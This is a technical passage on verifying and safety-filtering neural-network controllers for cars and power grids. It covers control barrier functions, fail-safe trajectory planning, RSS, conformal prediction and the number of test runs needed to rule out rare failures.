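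Proofs about driving in traffic would remain difficult even with perfect sensors and a small network. The envelopes for cars described here cover one lane and one other vehicle at a time. A proof for a junction with cyclists and pedestrians has to assume limits on what each of them will do. Those limits must allow for how people actually behave while ruling out enough that the car can still move.

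## Checking and correcting the controller while it runs

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and instead verify a smaller component, called a safety filter, that can overrule it. The filter sits between the controller and the plant, checks each learned command against a safety condition, and changes any command that fails. The proof covers only the filter and the plant, so the network can be of any size and trained in any way, and could even be an end-to-end driving network. However, the filter needs a model of the plant, measurements of its state and enough time to compute a correction.

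### A barrier condition for car following

A barrier certificate proves offline that a fixed closed loop stays safe. A control barrier function leaves the controller open and gives a limit on the command at each moment. Let h be a function of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only commands for which

h′ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number called the gain. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If h starts at 8 and γ is 1, h can never drop below 8e⁻ᵗ, which is 2.9 after 1 s and never reaches zero. Zhang, Kazma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems*, give the general theorem, which allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.

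The cruise control benchmark requires a gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 times the follower's speed v, so h = gap − 1.4v − 10. Suppose for now that the command sets the acceleration a directly. The gap changes at the rate v₀ − v, where v₀ is the lead car's speed, so

h′ = v₀ − v − 1.4a

and the condition becomes

a ≤ (v₀ − v + γh)/1.4

With a gap of 60 m, a speed of 30 m/s and a lead car at 20 m/s, h is 60 − 42 − 10 = 8. With a gain of 1, the acceleration may be at most (−10 + 8)/1.4 = −1.43 m/s². The filter would replace a network command of −0.5 m/s² with −1.43 m/s², but leave a command of −3 m/s² unchanged.

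When the controller issues several commands at once, such as the settings of ten generators, the filter finds the permitted combination closest to the original. It does this by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes the squared distance to the original commands under linear limits. Computers can usually solve small quadratic programs in less than a millisecond.

### When no permitted command exists

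Suppose the lead car is standing still, the follower drives at 30 m/s and the gap is 52 m. The gap exactly meets the specification, so h = 0 and the state counts as safe. But the condition requires braking of at least 30/1.4 = 21.4 m/s², which no ordinary brake can deliver. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop, so it will crash whatever the filter does.

The theorem therefore guarantees safety only if a permitted command exists in every state the filter is supposed to protect. Zhang and colleagues make this part of the definition of a valid control barrier function. Under that definition, every state with h ≥ 0 must be safe, and each must have a command that satisfies the condition.

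The car-following filter passes or fails depending on what the lead car is allowed to do. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s with exactly 52 m between them, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the follower brakes only as hard as the condition requires, the difference in speed approaches but never exceeds 11.2 m/s, so the required braking never exceeds 8 m/s². The filter can handle a lead car that brakes as hard as the follower can, but not a stationary car that comes into view too late or another driver who cuts in.

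A smaller gain makes the filter act earlier. Suppose the network fails to respond to a stationary car ahead and keeps commanding a speed of 30 m/s. With a gain of 1, the filter starts to brake at a gap of 82 m and the braking peaks at about 9.2 m/s², slightly above the car's limit of 8 m/s². With a gain of 0.5, it starts at 112 m and the braking peaks at about 6.5 m/s², which is within the limit. However, in ordinary traffic the smaller gain will also make the filter correct many commands that would have been safe.

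### Commands that act with a delay

In the benchmark, the acceleration follows the command c with a lag, a′ = −2a + 2c if we ignore air drag. Then c doesn't appear in h′ at all, and the filter can't affect h′ directly. The usual remedy is to apply the same idea twice. With a gain of 1, define

h₁ = h′ + h

and require h₁′ ≥ −h₁. If h₁ starts at or above zero, it stays there, which means that h′ ≥ −h, so h stays at or above zero too.

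As a result, h ≥ 0 is no longer enough at the start. In the example with a gap of 60 m, a car with zero acceleration has h₁ = −2. It should already have been braking at 1.43 m/s², and the filter can't make up for that instantly. The condition now also depends on the lead car's acceleration. If the follower is already braking at 2 m/s², the command must be −3.57 or lower if the lead car holds its speed, but −6.43 or lower if the lead car might be braking at 8 m/s². A filter that can't measure the lead car's acceleration has to assume that the lead car is braking as hard as it can.

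The relative degree is the number of differentiations needed before the command appears. It is 1 in the simple car model and 2 in the model with the lag. For voltages on a grid, it can be 5.

### What a filter does to performance

A filter can keep a system safe and still prevent the controller from completing its task. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) give a simple example in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*. A controller steers a point in a plane to the origin, and there is a round obstacle of radius 1 centered at (2, 0). Without the filter, every trajectory reaches the origin, but some go through the obstacle. With the filter, several trajectories stop at (3, 0), on the side of the obstacle farthest from the origin, and stay there.

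At (3, 0) the controller's command would move the point straight into the obstacle. The filter removes that movement completely, so the point gets stuck. A small push to one side doesn't free it, because the controller corrects sideways deviations five times as strongly as forward ones and pulls the point back. If it corrected both equally strongly, the point would slide around the obstacle. According to Ajeyemi and colleagues, choosing a different barrier function isn't enough to remove such traps.

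In traffic, the equivalent trap is a car that stops safely behind a parked van and never gets past it. One can check for such traps separately by computing the reachable set of the closed loop, including the filter. Ajeyemi and colleagues trained a network to imitate the filter, bounded the network's output with CROWN and widened the bounds to cover the imitation error. For 12 boxes of starting states, this took about 2 s and showed whether the system ends at the origin or in the trap. They measured the imitation error only at points on a mesh, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the error between those points.

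### Filters during training

Learning by trial and error is dangerous on a real car or grid, so researchers can also use the filter during reinforcement learning, a technique called shielding. The network can then try any command, and the filter replaces those that would break the safety condition.

The learning algorithm has to take the replacements into account. If it records a command of −0.5 when the car braked at 1.43 m/s², it attributes the result to the wrong command. The network may also come to depend on the filter. A cruise controller with a reward for speed could learn to accelerate constantly and let the filter do all the braking, which keeps the car at the edge of the safe set. A penalty for each correction discourages this, and it matters most if the network may later run without the filter.

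A shield also depends on its barrier function being correct. Albustami and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Zhao, Wang and Yue that filters a grid controller's commands during reinforcement learning. Its barrier function is a neural network, which they checked by experiment rather than proof. As with the learned certificates for grids, the states between samples remain unchecked.

### Emergency plans for cars

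Engineers check a car's whole planned movement in traffic, rather than only limiting its next acceleration, because other road users can move in many ways and swerving may work where braking doesn't. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) computed the space a car could occupy while following its plan, given sensor noise and disturbances, and compared it with the space other road users could occupy. They tested this method on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

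The Munich group around Althoff later added an emergency plan. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a cycle that repeats throughout the drive:

1. For each road user, compute every position that he or she could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
2. Take the trajectory that the car's planner wants to follow and find the last moment at which an escape is still certain to exist.
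3. From that moment, compute a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all of those positions and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
4. If this succeeds, follow the planner's trajectory. If it fails, continue with the last verified trajectory, including its fail-safe ending.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. After that it always has a verified trajectory, which it replaces only with another verified one. If the planner failed constantly, the car would stop often but wouldn't cause a collision.

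To decide which states are safe indefinitely, Pek and Althoff use a stopping distance like the one in the KeYmaera X proof for two cars, with a reaction time ρ:

d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v₀²/(2B)

As before, b is the car's own braking and B is the hardest braking of the car ahead. With values from the test drives (ρ = 0.3 s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 5 m/s²), two cars travelling at 13.9 m/s need 9 m between them, and a car approaching a stationary one at that speed needs 28 m to stop. Swerving into a free lane 3.5 m away at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² takes about 1.2 s, including the reaction time. The car travels 17 m in that time, so it can wait longer before swerving around a stationary car than before braking for it.

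*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that guarantees "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. If another driver runs a red light, there may still be a crash, but the car won't be to blame. The method mostly ignores a car following behind, because the law requires that car to keep its distance. This avoids the difficulty with cars both ahead and behind, but the guarantee doesn't cover a driver behind who is looking at a phone.

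The assumed limits on how other road users can move must be loose enough to include every movement they could actually make. *The accident preventers* (2020), an announcement from the Technical University of Munich, explains that the models of road users allow more movement than real people and cars are capable of. Simple models of this kind are quick to compute and safe to rely on.

### Test drives and false alarms

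Pek and Althoff ran 127 test drives with a BMW 7 Series at up to 15 m/s. The other road users were foam dummies or existed only in the car's software. In one test, they replaced the planner with one that chose random speeds and wove from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s toward a foam car without reacting to it. After 7 s, the car switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the dummy.

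In another test, a simulated car cut in and made an emergency stop, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a pedestrian who had stepped into the road, with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s². The check took between 13 and 26 ms in the three tests they describe in detail, and the car avoided a collision in all 127. (The university's announcement speaks of evaluating the sensor data every millisecond, which is faster than these published times.)

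Staged tests can't show how often such a system would interfere in normal driving. To find out, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17 km commuter route into Munich and afterwards checked the driver's choices as if a planner had made them. They report the worst of four drives. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed, or 1.6%. Their percentages imply the following causes:

| Cause of the failed check | Number |
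|---|---|
| Justified: driver too close to the car ahead | 26 |
| Justified: too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Justified: pedestrian stepping into the road | 3 |
| Unjustified: right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 |
| Unjustified: solver found no trajectory | 14 |
| Unjustified: car ahead left the mapped road | 7 |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. That seems tolerable, and better rules and a better solver should remove most of these cases. But 0.9% of checks is still many when a car runs several per second, and a following driver may not expect the braking. The test also replayed a recording, so the braking couldn't affect what happened next.

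The 2020 study by Pek and colleagues simulated harder situations, recorded in real city traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports the same for planners that use machine learning. Its scenarios include a left turn at an intersection, lane changes in dense traffic and jaywalking pedestrians. Participants in a study with adaptive cruise control also felt safer and more comfortable with the safety layer.

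These results support the induction argument, but they depend on the car detecting every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Hidden areas need separate treatment, such as assuming that a car may be just out of sight. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) covers these areas and also discusses how hard the car should brake in an emergency. From 15 m/s, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 7.5 s and a firmer one at 4 m/s² takes 3.75 s. If another car may speed up or slow down by 2 m/s², the range of its possible positions is about 28 m long after 3.75 s and 112 m after 7.5 s. Gentle emergency stops therefore make any plan harder to verify, and the car drives more cautiously the rest of the time. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

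Newer methods are designed to interfere less with the controller. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) repair a trajectory that breaks a traffic rule instead of planning a new one. They use a logic solver and reachability analysis to determine whether and how the trajectory can be repaired, and they tested the method in detailed simulators and in the real world. *SanDRA* (2025) applies online verification to a large language model's driving decisions and computes fail-safe plans in parallel. Online verification suits this case because nobody could verify the language model itself.

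### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, starts from a similar idea of blame. It defines safe distances ahead and to the side, and the car has to respond properly, usually by braking, when a distance becomes too short. For a car following another, the distance is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v₀²/(2B)

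or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It has the same structure as the Munich formula, except that the follower may accelerate at up to a during the reaction time. With both cars at 13.9 m/s, the same values as before and a = 2 m/s², RSS requires 11.2 m instead of 9 m. The extra distance makes sense for an unverified controller, which might well be accelerating when the danger appears.

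The bigger difference is that RSS compares the current distances with formulas, while the Munich method constructs an escape route around the predicted positions of everyone nearby. The RSS check is simple and fast. Constructing a route takes more computing, but it also shows that an escape route exists.

Pek and Althoff argue that RSS, a rival to their own method, can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules, and that it lacks a formal specification to verify trajectories against. The first objection partly applies to their method too, because it assumes that others follow traffic rules. But traffic rules are written down, so a court or regulator can more easily check who broke them.

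### A safety filter for the full grid model

For grids, the most complete study is *Power System CBFs*, in which Albustami and colleagues build a filter for the full DAE, so that it can protect voltages as well as frequency. The filter adjusts the reference signals of the generators' voltage regulators and turbine governors. For the frequency and voltage limits it uses

h = Δ² − (ω − 1)² and h = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v)

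where ω and v are in units of their nominal values and Δ is the allowed frequency deviation.

The filter must compute each voltage's rate of change from the power balance. Suppose the balance at one bus gives the voltage v = 1 + 0.2x − 0.1w, where x is a generator variable and w is the load. Then v′ = 0.2x′ − 0.1w′, so the filter needs the load's rate of change as well as its size. In a real grid, this step requires solving the linearized balance equations of the whole network.

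Zhang and colleagues show that a filter can fail to keep a system safe if it ignores the algebraic equations. In their model of a wind turbine, an ordinary filter started with h = 0.13 and worked as intended until no command satisfied its condition. After that, h fell to −0.11, outside the safe set.

Delays make the grid filter more complicated than the car's. A new reference passes through the regulator or governor before it affects the generator, and the filter adds a short lag that the mathematics requires. The relative degree is 3 for frequency and 4 or 5 for voltage, depending on the regulator. With a relative degree of 5, the filter needs the load's first four derivatives, which are known exactly in simulation but would be hard to measure in a real grid. For example, a 10 Hz ripple of 0.1% of the load has a fourth derivative of about 16,000 per s⁴, nearly as large as the peak of about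 19,500 in one of the study's test ramps.

The filter's commands can also be too limited to meet the condition, as with the car's brakes. Albustami and colleagues give an exact test for this, which sets each command to whichever of its limits helps most and checks whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the filter violates the condition by as little as possible, subject to a penalty. They call the amount of violation slack, and prove that if it never exceeds ξ, h can't fall below −ξ divided by the product of the gains. With three gains of 2, that bound is −ξ/8. A similar bound covers the time between updates, when the command stays fixed.

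### What the grid filter achieved in simulation

The tests used two standard grids, the four-generator Kundur two-area system and the ten-generator IEEE 39-bus system. The table shows the paper's barrier values converted to the largest deviation from nominal. The limits are 5% for voltage and 0.5 Hz for frequency.

| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Kundur, 5% more load, voltage filter | 4.3% | 2.8% |
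| Kundur, 5% more load, voltage and frequency filter | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Kundur, loss of a generator, frequency filter | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| 39-bus, 15% more load, voltage filter | 16% | 8.1% |
| 39-bus, 20% more load, voltage filter | collapse after 2.6 s | 9.1% |

In the last test, load rose by 20% in 2 s, and the voltage collapsed without the filter. With the filter, the voltage did not collapse during the 3.8 s simulation, but it still left its permitted band, so this result is not a safety guarantee. The size of the combined command shows that all ten voltage references reached their limits at the same time. A stronger result would have needed more equipment or more capable equipment, rather than a better filter.

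The filter needed slack in both Kundur load tests too. The voltages stayed within the band, but the theorem didn't guarantee this. The two tests are also hard to compare, because the paper describes the load increase as the same in both but doesn't explain why the deviation without the filter is 4.3% in one and 9.5% in the other.

In a sixth test, the 39-bus grid lost a generator, but its own governors kept the frequency within the limit, so the filter correctly did not intervene.

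The filter supervises the voltage at seven of the ten generators in the 39-bus system. The other buses have no local device that the filter could use, so it doesn't protect them, although customers are connected there too.

The filter took at most 15 ms per step on average, within the 20 ms available, and solving the quadratic program took less than 0.3 ms of that. But individual steps took up to 87 ms during the voltage tests, so a real installation would have to hold the previous command until the filter finishes, or use faster software.

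### The offline certificates

Albustami and colleagues also computed reachable sets for the grid to prove safety in advance. To do this, they had to decide which load changes to allow. Limiting only the derivatives of the load was useless, because the load would grow to about 4,000 times its normal size if the fourth derivative stayed at its peak value for 1.5 s. They instead allowed a planned load change with a forecast error of 1%.

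Verification succeeded in two cases, both with a load increase of only 2%. On the Kundur system, the proof covers the voltages at all four generators for 1.5 s, with a margin of at least 0.013 of nominal voltage. On the 39-bus system, the proof covers the speeds of all ten generators for 2.5 s, but not voltage, and the frequency stays within about 0.1 Hz of nominal. This second proof took about 8 minutes to compute, which is fast enough for planning but far too slow for use during a disturbance.

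These certificates provide little information about the filter, because the proofs don't rely on it to correct anything. The calculation can assume either that the filter never acts or that its commands may take any value within their limits, and the paper doesn't state which assumption it used for the two proofs. The tests in which the filter intervened most, including the one where it prevented a collapse, have no certificate, because a certificate requires that the filter can always satisfy its condition.

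However, a proof that allows every command within the limits has an advantage for learned controllers, because it holds for any network that sends its commands through those channels, no matter how badly the network behaves. The framework explicitly allows learned controllers, but the tests used only conventional ones, so nobody has yet shown how well the filter works when a network keeps giving bad commands.

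Some of the theorem's assumptions were also checked only on samples. The relative degree has to be the same throughout the region of operation, or the command could lose its effect on h at some state. Albustami and colleagues checked this at the operating point and at 30 random states within 5% of it. The values were reassuringly far from zero, but the researchers describe this as a check of the neighborhood, not a proof. The theory also leaves out hard limits and deadbands inside the generators' controllers, and they designed the tests to avoid both.

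The filter isn't yet practical for larger grids. Before it can run, software has to derive its formulas from the grid's equations. This took seconds for the Kundur system, with about 60 algebraic variables, and minutes for the 39-bus system, with about 170. For a 140-bus grid with about 600, the derivation didn't finish in a practical time.

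## Statistical guarantees for cameras and unknown dynamics

A safety filter can supervise a network that nobody has verified, but it needs the state of the plant. In many vehicles that information comes from a camera and a second network that interprets the images, so a misread image can give both the filter and the controller the wrong state. A proof would have to cover every image the camera might produce, and nobody can write down that set. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Such images depend on the distance, but also on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

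The set of all pixel combinations is easy to define but makes the proof hopeless. Even an image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of gray has about 10³⁰⁸ versions. Almost all look like static, and some would probably make the network give the worst command it can. Allowing only slight changes to recorded images is too restrictive because it leaves out a new shadow or skid mark. Researchers instead replace the camera with something they can analyze: a limit on its errors, a network that generates images, or statistics from recorded runs.

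### Bounding the perception error

When one network estimates the state from an image and a controller acts on the estimate, a known limit on the estimation error lets the proof leave out the image. The proof can treat the error as another disturbance and require safety for every estimate within that limit of the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses this idea to compute the states from which the worst errors lead to a failure. For a simple control rule, the method can calculate the worst error exactly. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands that any allowed estimate could produce, and the analysis uses the worst command within those bounds.

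In their main example, an aircraft taxies at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centerline. A network looks at images from a wing camera and estimates the distance p from the centerline, in meters, and the heading error θ, in radians. The aircraft then turns at the rate

u = tan(−0.013p − 0.44θ)

A constant error in the heading estimate shifts the aircraft's path sideways, because the aircraft stops turning when the two terms cancel. If the estimate is always off by 1 degree (0.0175 radians), the aircraft settles 0.44 × 0.0175/0.013 = 0.59 m from the centerline. An error of about 17 degrees would bring it to the edge of the runway.

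Lin and colleagues set their error limits using test images made with a flight simulator. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centerline stays on the runway for 20 s if every error is within limits that contain 99.68% of the observed errors. With limits that contain 99.7%, the worst errors can take the aircraft off the runway, though some controllers with other gains still keep it on.

The 99.68% is the share of test errors that fell within the limits, not the probability of a safe run. If the network made one estimate per second and the errors were independent, there would be a 6% chance that at least one of 20 estimates fell outside the limits. But a single bad estimate would rarely take the aircraft off the runway, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. The probability of a safe run could therefore be higher or lower than 99.68%.

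The other system is a simulated rover that drives among obstacles in the dark. The limit on its position error grows by 0.1 m in each direction for every second its headlights are off. The analysis shows how long the rover can safely drive without headlights, so the rover can save energy by switching them on only when necessary.

Random testing of the rover did much worse than the analysis. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state and still missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision. The results had stopped changing after a tenth of the runs, so an engineer could easily have concluded that the test was complete.

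Like other grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi methods, this one suits systems with few variables. On a simplified rover problem, its unsafe set was about a third to a half as large as the one NNV computed. The proofs are sound for the stated error limits, but they do not show that the limits hold for new images, such as a runway in fog.

### Generating the images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) had studied the same taxiing task in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replacing the camera with a generative network. They trained it on 10,000 simulated images of one 200 m stretch of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centerline is visible. Its output is an 8-by-16-pixel image. Feeding that image into the controller creates a single network with only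 four inputs, few enough for verification tools to handle.

Katz and colleagues divided an aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command for each cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees is near the center after 16 seconds and stays there.

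The proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the chosen range of its extra inputs. Katz and colleagues checked how well those images match the training images by searching for the generated image closest to each training image. One generator did badly, apparently because it produced only the stretches of runway between the dashes. A proof with that generator would not have covered images with a dash. Even when the match is good, this check can't detect conditions missing from the training images, such as other runways, rain or darkness.

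Cai and colleagues applied the approach to a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle, using larger image networks. They divided distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Analyzing one control period at a time proved no cell safe, even those where the car is almost at rest and far from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and a car at 0.3 m/s moves only 1.5 cm in a 0.05 s period, but the tool counts the whole next cell as reachable. Over many periods, this error extends the computed reachable set to the obstacle.

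Treating three periods as one function reduced the error. For one controller, the tool then proved 2,669 cells safe, simulations found failures in 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided. When the controller acted 5 times a second instead of 20, only 3.5% of cells remained undecided, although the number with simulated failures rose by 4.4%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. The extra inputs to their image generator could vary by only 0.01 in either direction, so the proof probably covered little variation between images at the same distance.

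Such inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range they should have, and a wide range can make the reachable sets grow extremely large. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes them. Its world model maps each state to exactly one image of 96 by 96 pixels. The model is trained to reproduce the camera image and to make the controller give the same command as it would for the camera image.

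This makes the reachable sets much tighter, but one image per state can't represent changes in weather or lighting. The images are also still the main source of error. In another version of the work, Geng and colleagues attribute 67% to 78% of the over-approximation, depending on the system, to bounding the images and the controller's response to them, and the rest to the plant.

### Conformal prediction

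Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to connect such a proof to the original camera. Suppose an engineer records n runs and gives each a score, such as the largest error in the estimated distance to the car ahead. The next run will have a score too. If the n + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded score is therefore k/(n + 1), or more if there are ties. To make this at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed miss rate, the engineer chooses

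k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a miss rate of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 1.2 m, the probability that the error stays within 1.2 m throughout the next run is at least 95%. If the controller is proven safe for all errors up to 1.2 m, the next run is safe with at least that probability. With fewer than 19 runs, k would be larger than n, and the method gives no finite limit.

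Using one score for the whole run takes much less data than setting a separate limit for each of 50 control periods and adding up the miss rates. With separate limits, each period's miss rate could be at most 0.1%, which would take at least 999 recorded runs.

The 95% refers to the whole procedure of recording 99 runs, setting the limit and making one new run. Once the limit is fixed, the probability that later runs stay within it can be below 95%, because an unlucky set of recordings can give a limit that is too low. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 recorded runs, this happens in 43.6% of cases.

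An engineer who wants to use one limit for years can get a stronger guarantee by choosing a higher score as the limit. With 99 runs, choosing the second-largest score gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will stay within the limit. This claim requires at least 59 runs, and with exactly 59, the limit must be the largest score.

Neither version guarantees 95% under each condition separately. If 4% of drives happen at dusk, the error could exceed the limit on all of them and the guarantee would still hold.

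Geng and colleagues use the rule to transfer their proofs from the world model to the original system. The score is the largest distance between the two systems' paths from the same starting state. They widen the world model's reachable set by the 95% limit on this score.

The widening can greatly reduce the share of successful starting cells that the method can verify. In the cart-pole problem, the pole must end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright, and the limit is 0.093 radians, so the world model has to keep the pole within about 6.7 degrees. The verified share fell from 85% to 13%. It fell from 93% to 65% for a pendulum, but only from 96% to 94% for a car that has to climb a hill.

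The theorem covers the whole path, but the published calculation widens only the final set, so it supports a claim only about the final state. The "real" system in these tests is also a simulator that renders images, so the results don't involve a physical camera. The other version of the work leaves out the conformal step and limits its claims to the world model.

### When the equations are missing

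Conformal prediction can also help when nobody has equations for the plant. Huang and colleagues fit a linear model to recorded runs, compute its reachable sets with zonotopes and widen them by a conformal limit on the model's prediction error. Engineers therefore don't have to guess a bound on the noise. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead use conformal intervals for the unknown dynamics at each time step. They also train controllers to lengthen the horizon over which the safety guarantee holds.

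The resulting sets can omit states that the system can reach, so they are not reachable sets in the strict sense. If 3% of runs swerve into the next lane, a set that contains 95% of runs may leave that lane out. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) gives further conditions, on the system and on how densely the samples cover the set, under which covering most runs also gives an accurate outline of the reachable set.

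### A larger stability region for inverters

On grids, statistics can extend a region that a proof has already certified. In *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study inverters whose conventional controller makes them behave like generators, so the swing equation describes them. They first train a neural Lyapunov function and check it on a mesh of points, using a Lipschitz constant as in the railway study. This certifies a core region, provided that the constant is a true upper bound and a separate proof covers the states near the operating point.

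Outside the core, the method relies on simulation and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from scattered values and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Here the function is 1 at stable states and 0 at unstable ones. The algorithm simulates states where the uncertainty is high but stability still seems likely, updates the estimate and repeats. It finally adds the states connected to the core for which

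mean − 3 × standard deviation ≥ 0.9

The table gives the share of the studied area that each region covers. For three and four inverters, this share is an average over two-dimensional slices.

| Inverters | State variables | Certified core | Core plus extension | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13.8% | 44.6% | fewer than 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.9% | 24.0% | 220 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.0% | 17.8% | 220 |

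Liu and colleagues also call the extended region certified, but only the core has a proof. No theorem in the paper justifies reading the threshold as a confidence level. The Gaussian process assumes a smooth function, but stability jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary. The process's uncertainty also depends mostly on where the simulated states are, and much less on whether they were stable.

The paper tests the boundary with example simulations just inside and just outside it. Simulating randomly chosen states would provide stronger evidence. If 299 random states from the extension were all stable in simulation, one could be 95% confident that at most 1% of the extension is unstable.

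For the single inverter, the energy argument for one generator on a line does better than the statistical method. With the paper's values, it proves stability for about 60% of the same area without simulation. The extension is more useful for the larger systems, where the lines lose power and the simple energy argument therefore no longer works.

Although the paper calls its simulations electromagnetic transient simulations, they solve the same swing equations as the proof, with fixed voltages. They can show that a state is unstable in the model, but can't reveal problems the model leaves out, such as an inverter reaching its current limit.

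### When future runs differ from the recorded ones

Conformal limits, image generators and error limits from test images all depend on the future resembling the recorded data. Suppose a car's error exceeds its limit in 5% of runs on dry roads. In winter, 20% of runs are in snow, and the error exceeds the limit in half of those. The error then exceeds the limit in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% of winter runs, and this increase cannot be detected from the original recordings.

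A new controller can cause the same problem by taking the system to states that are rare in the recordings. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by calibrating the model's prediction errors instead of the states. If the model is good, those errors come mostly from noise, which doesn't depend on the controller. In their experiments, the sets still contained more than 99% of runs on average after the starting states and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states did worse.

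Other methods allow for a change of limited size. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes one in which every score may move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of runs may also change in any way. To allow for this, the engineer chooses a higher score and adds ε. In the example with 99 runs, allowing 2% of runs to change arbitrarily means taking the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th. If that score is 1.5 m and ε is 0.3 m, the new limit is 1.8 m. If 5% of runs may change arbitrarily, no finite limit can guarantee a miss rate of 5%.

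*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the average change across runs. Its sets allow for a chosen amount of movement in each run, and the added risk depends on the ratio of the average change to that amount. If runs move by 1 cm on average and the sets allow for 50 cm, at most 2% of runs can move further than that.

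*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for keeping the calibration data up to date. The method observes a quantity such as traffic density during the drive, uses a generative model to produce artificial runs for the observed value, and calibrates its limits on those runs. It also widens the limits to allow for the difference between artificial and real behavior. In a simulator with other moving agents, the method kept its coverage under several kinds of change, while an earlier method with a fixed calibration had more safety violations.

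All of these methods require the engineer to specify the largest change they must tolerate. The engineer can't determine this limit from recordings made before the change, and so has to rely on judgment or continued monitoring.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

Even a valid 95% guarantee is far too weak for most roads and grids. If a run lasts 5 s, as in the cruise control benchmark, a car makes 720 runs an hour, and a 5% miss rate leaves 36 of them outside the guarantee. Most of those wouldn't end in a crash, but any of them could. If one run in a million ended in a crash, the car would crash about every 1,400 hours, or every 70,000 km at 50 km/h, which is much more often than human drivers typically do.

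Grids have fewer critical events, but a single failure can affect millions of people. With ten sizable disturbances a day, a miss rate of 5% leaves about 180 a year outside the guarantee. An operator who accepts at most one failure in ten years needs a failure rate of no more than 1 in 36,500 disturbances.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05, so

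n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 36,500 | about 109,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the required number of runs from 3 million to about 4.7 million, and any change to the network means repeating the runs. Three million runs of 5 s take 174 days of continuous driving, which a fleet of 100 cars could complete in two days. But runs on the same roads in the same weather are far from independent, and two days of summer driving would not test the controller in snow. A grid with ten disturbances a day would need 30 years to record 109,000 of them, and more than 800 years to record 3 million. Simulation can provide that many runs quickly, but the result then applies to the simulator rather than the real system.

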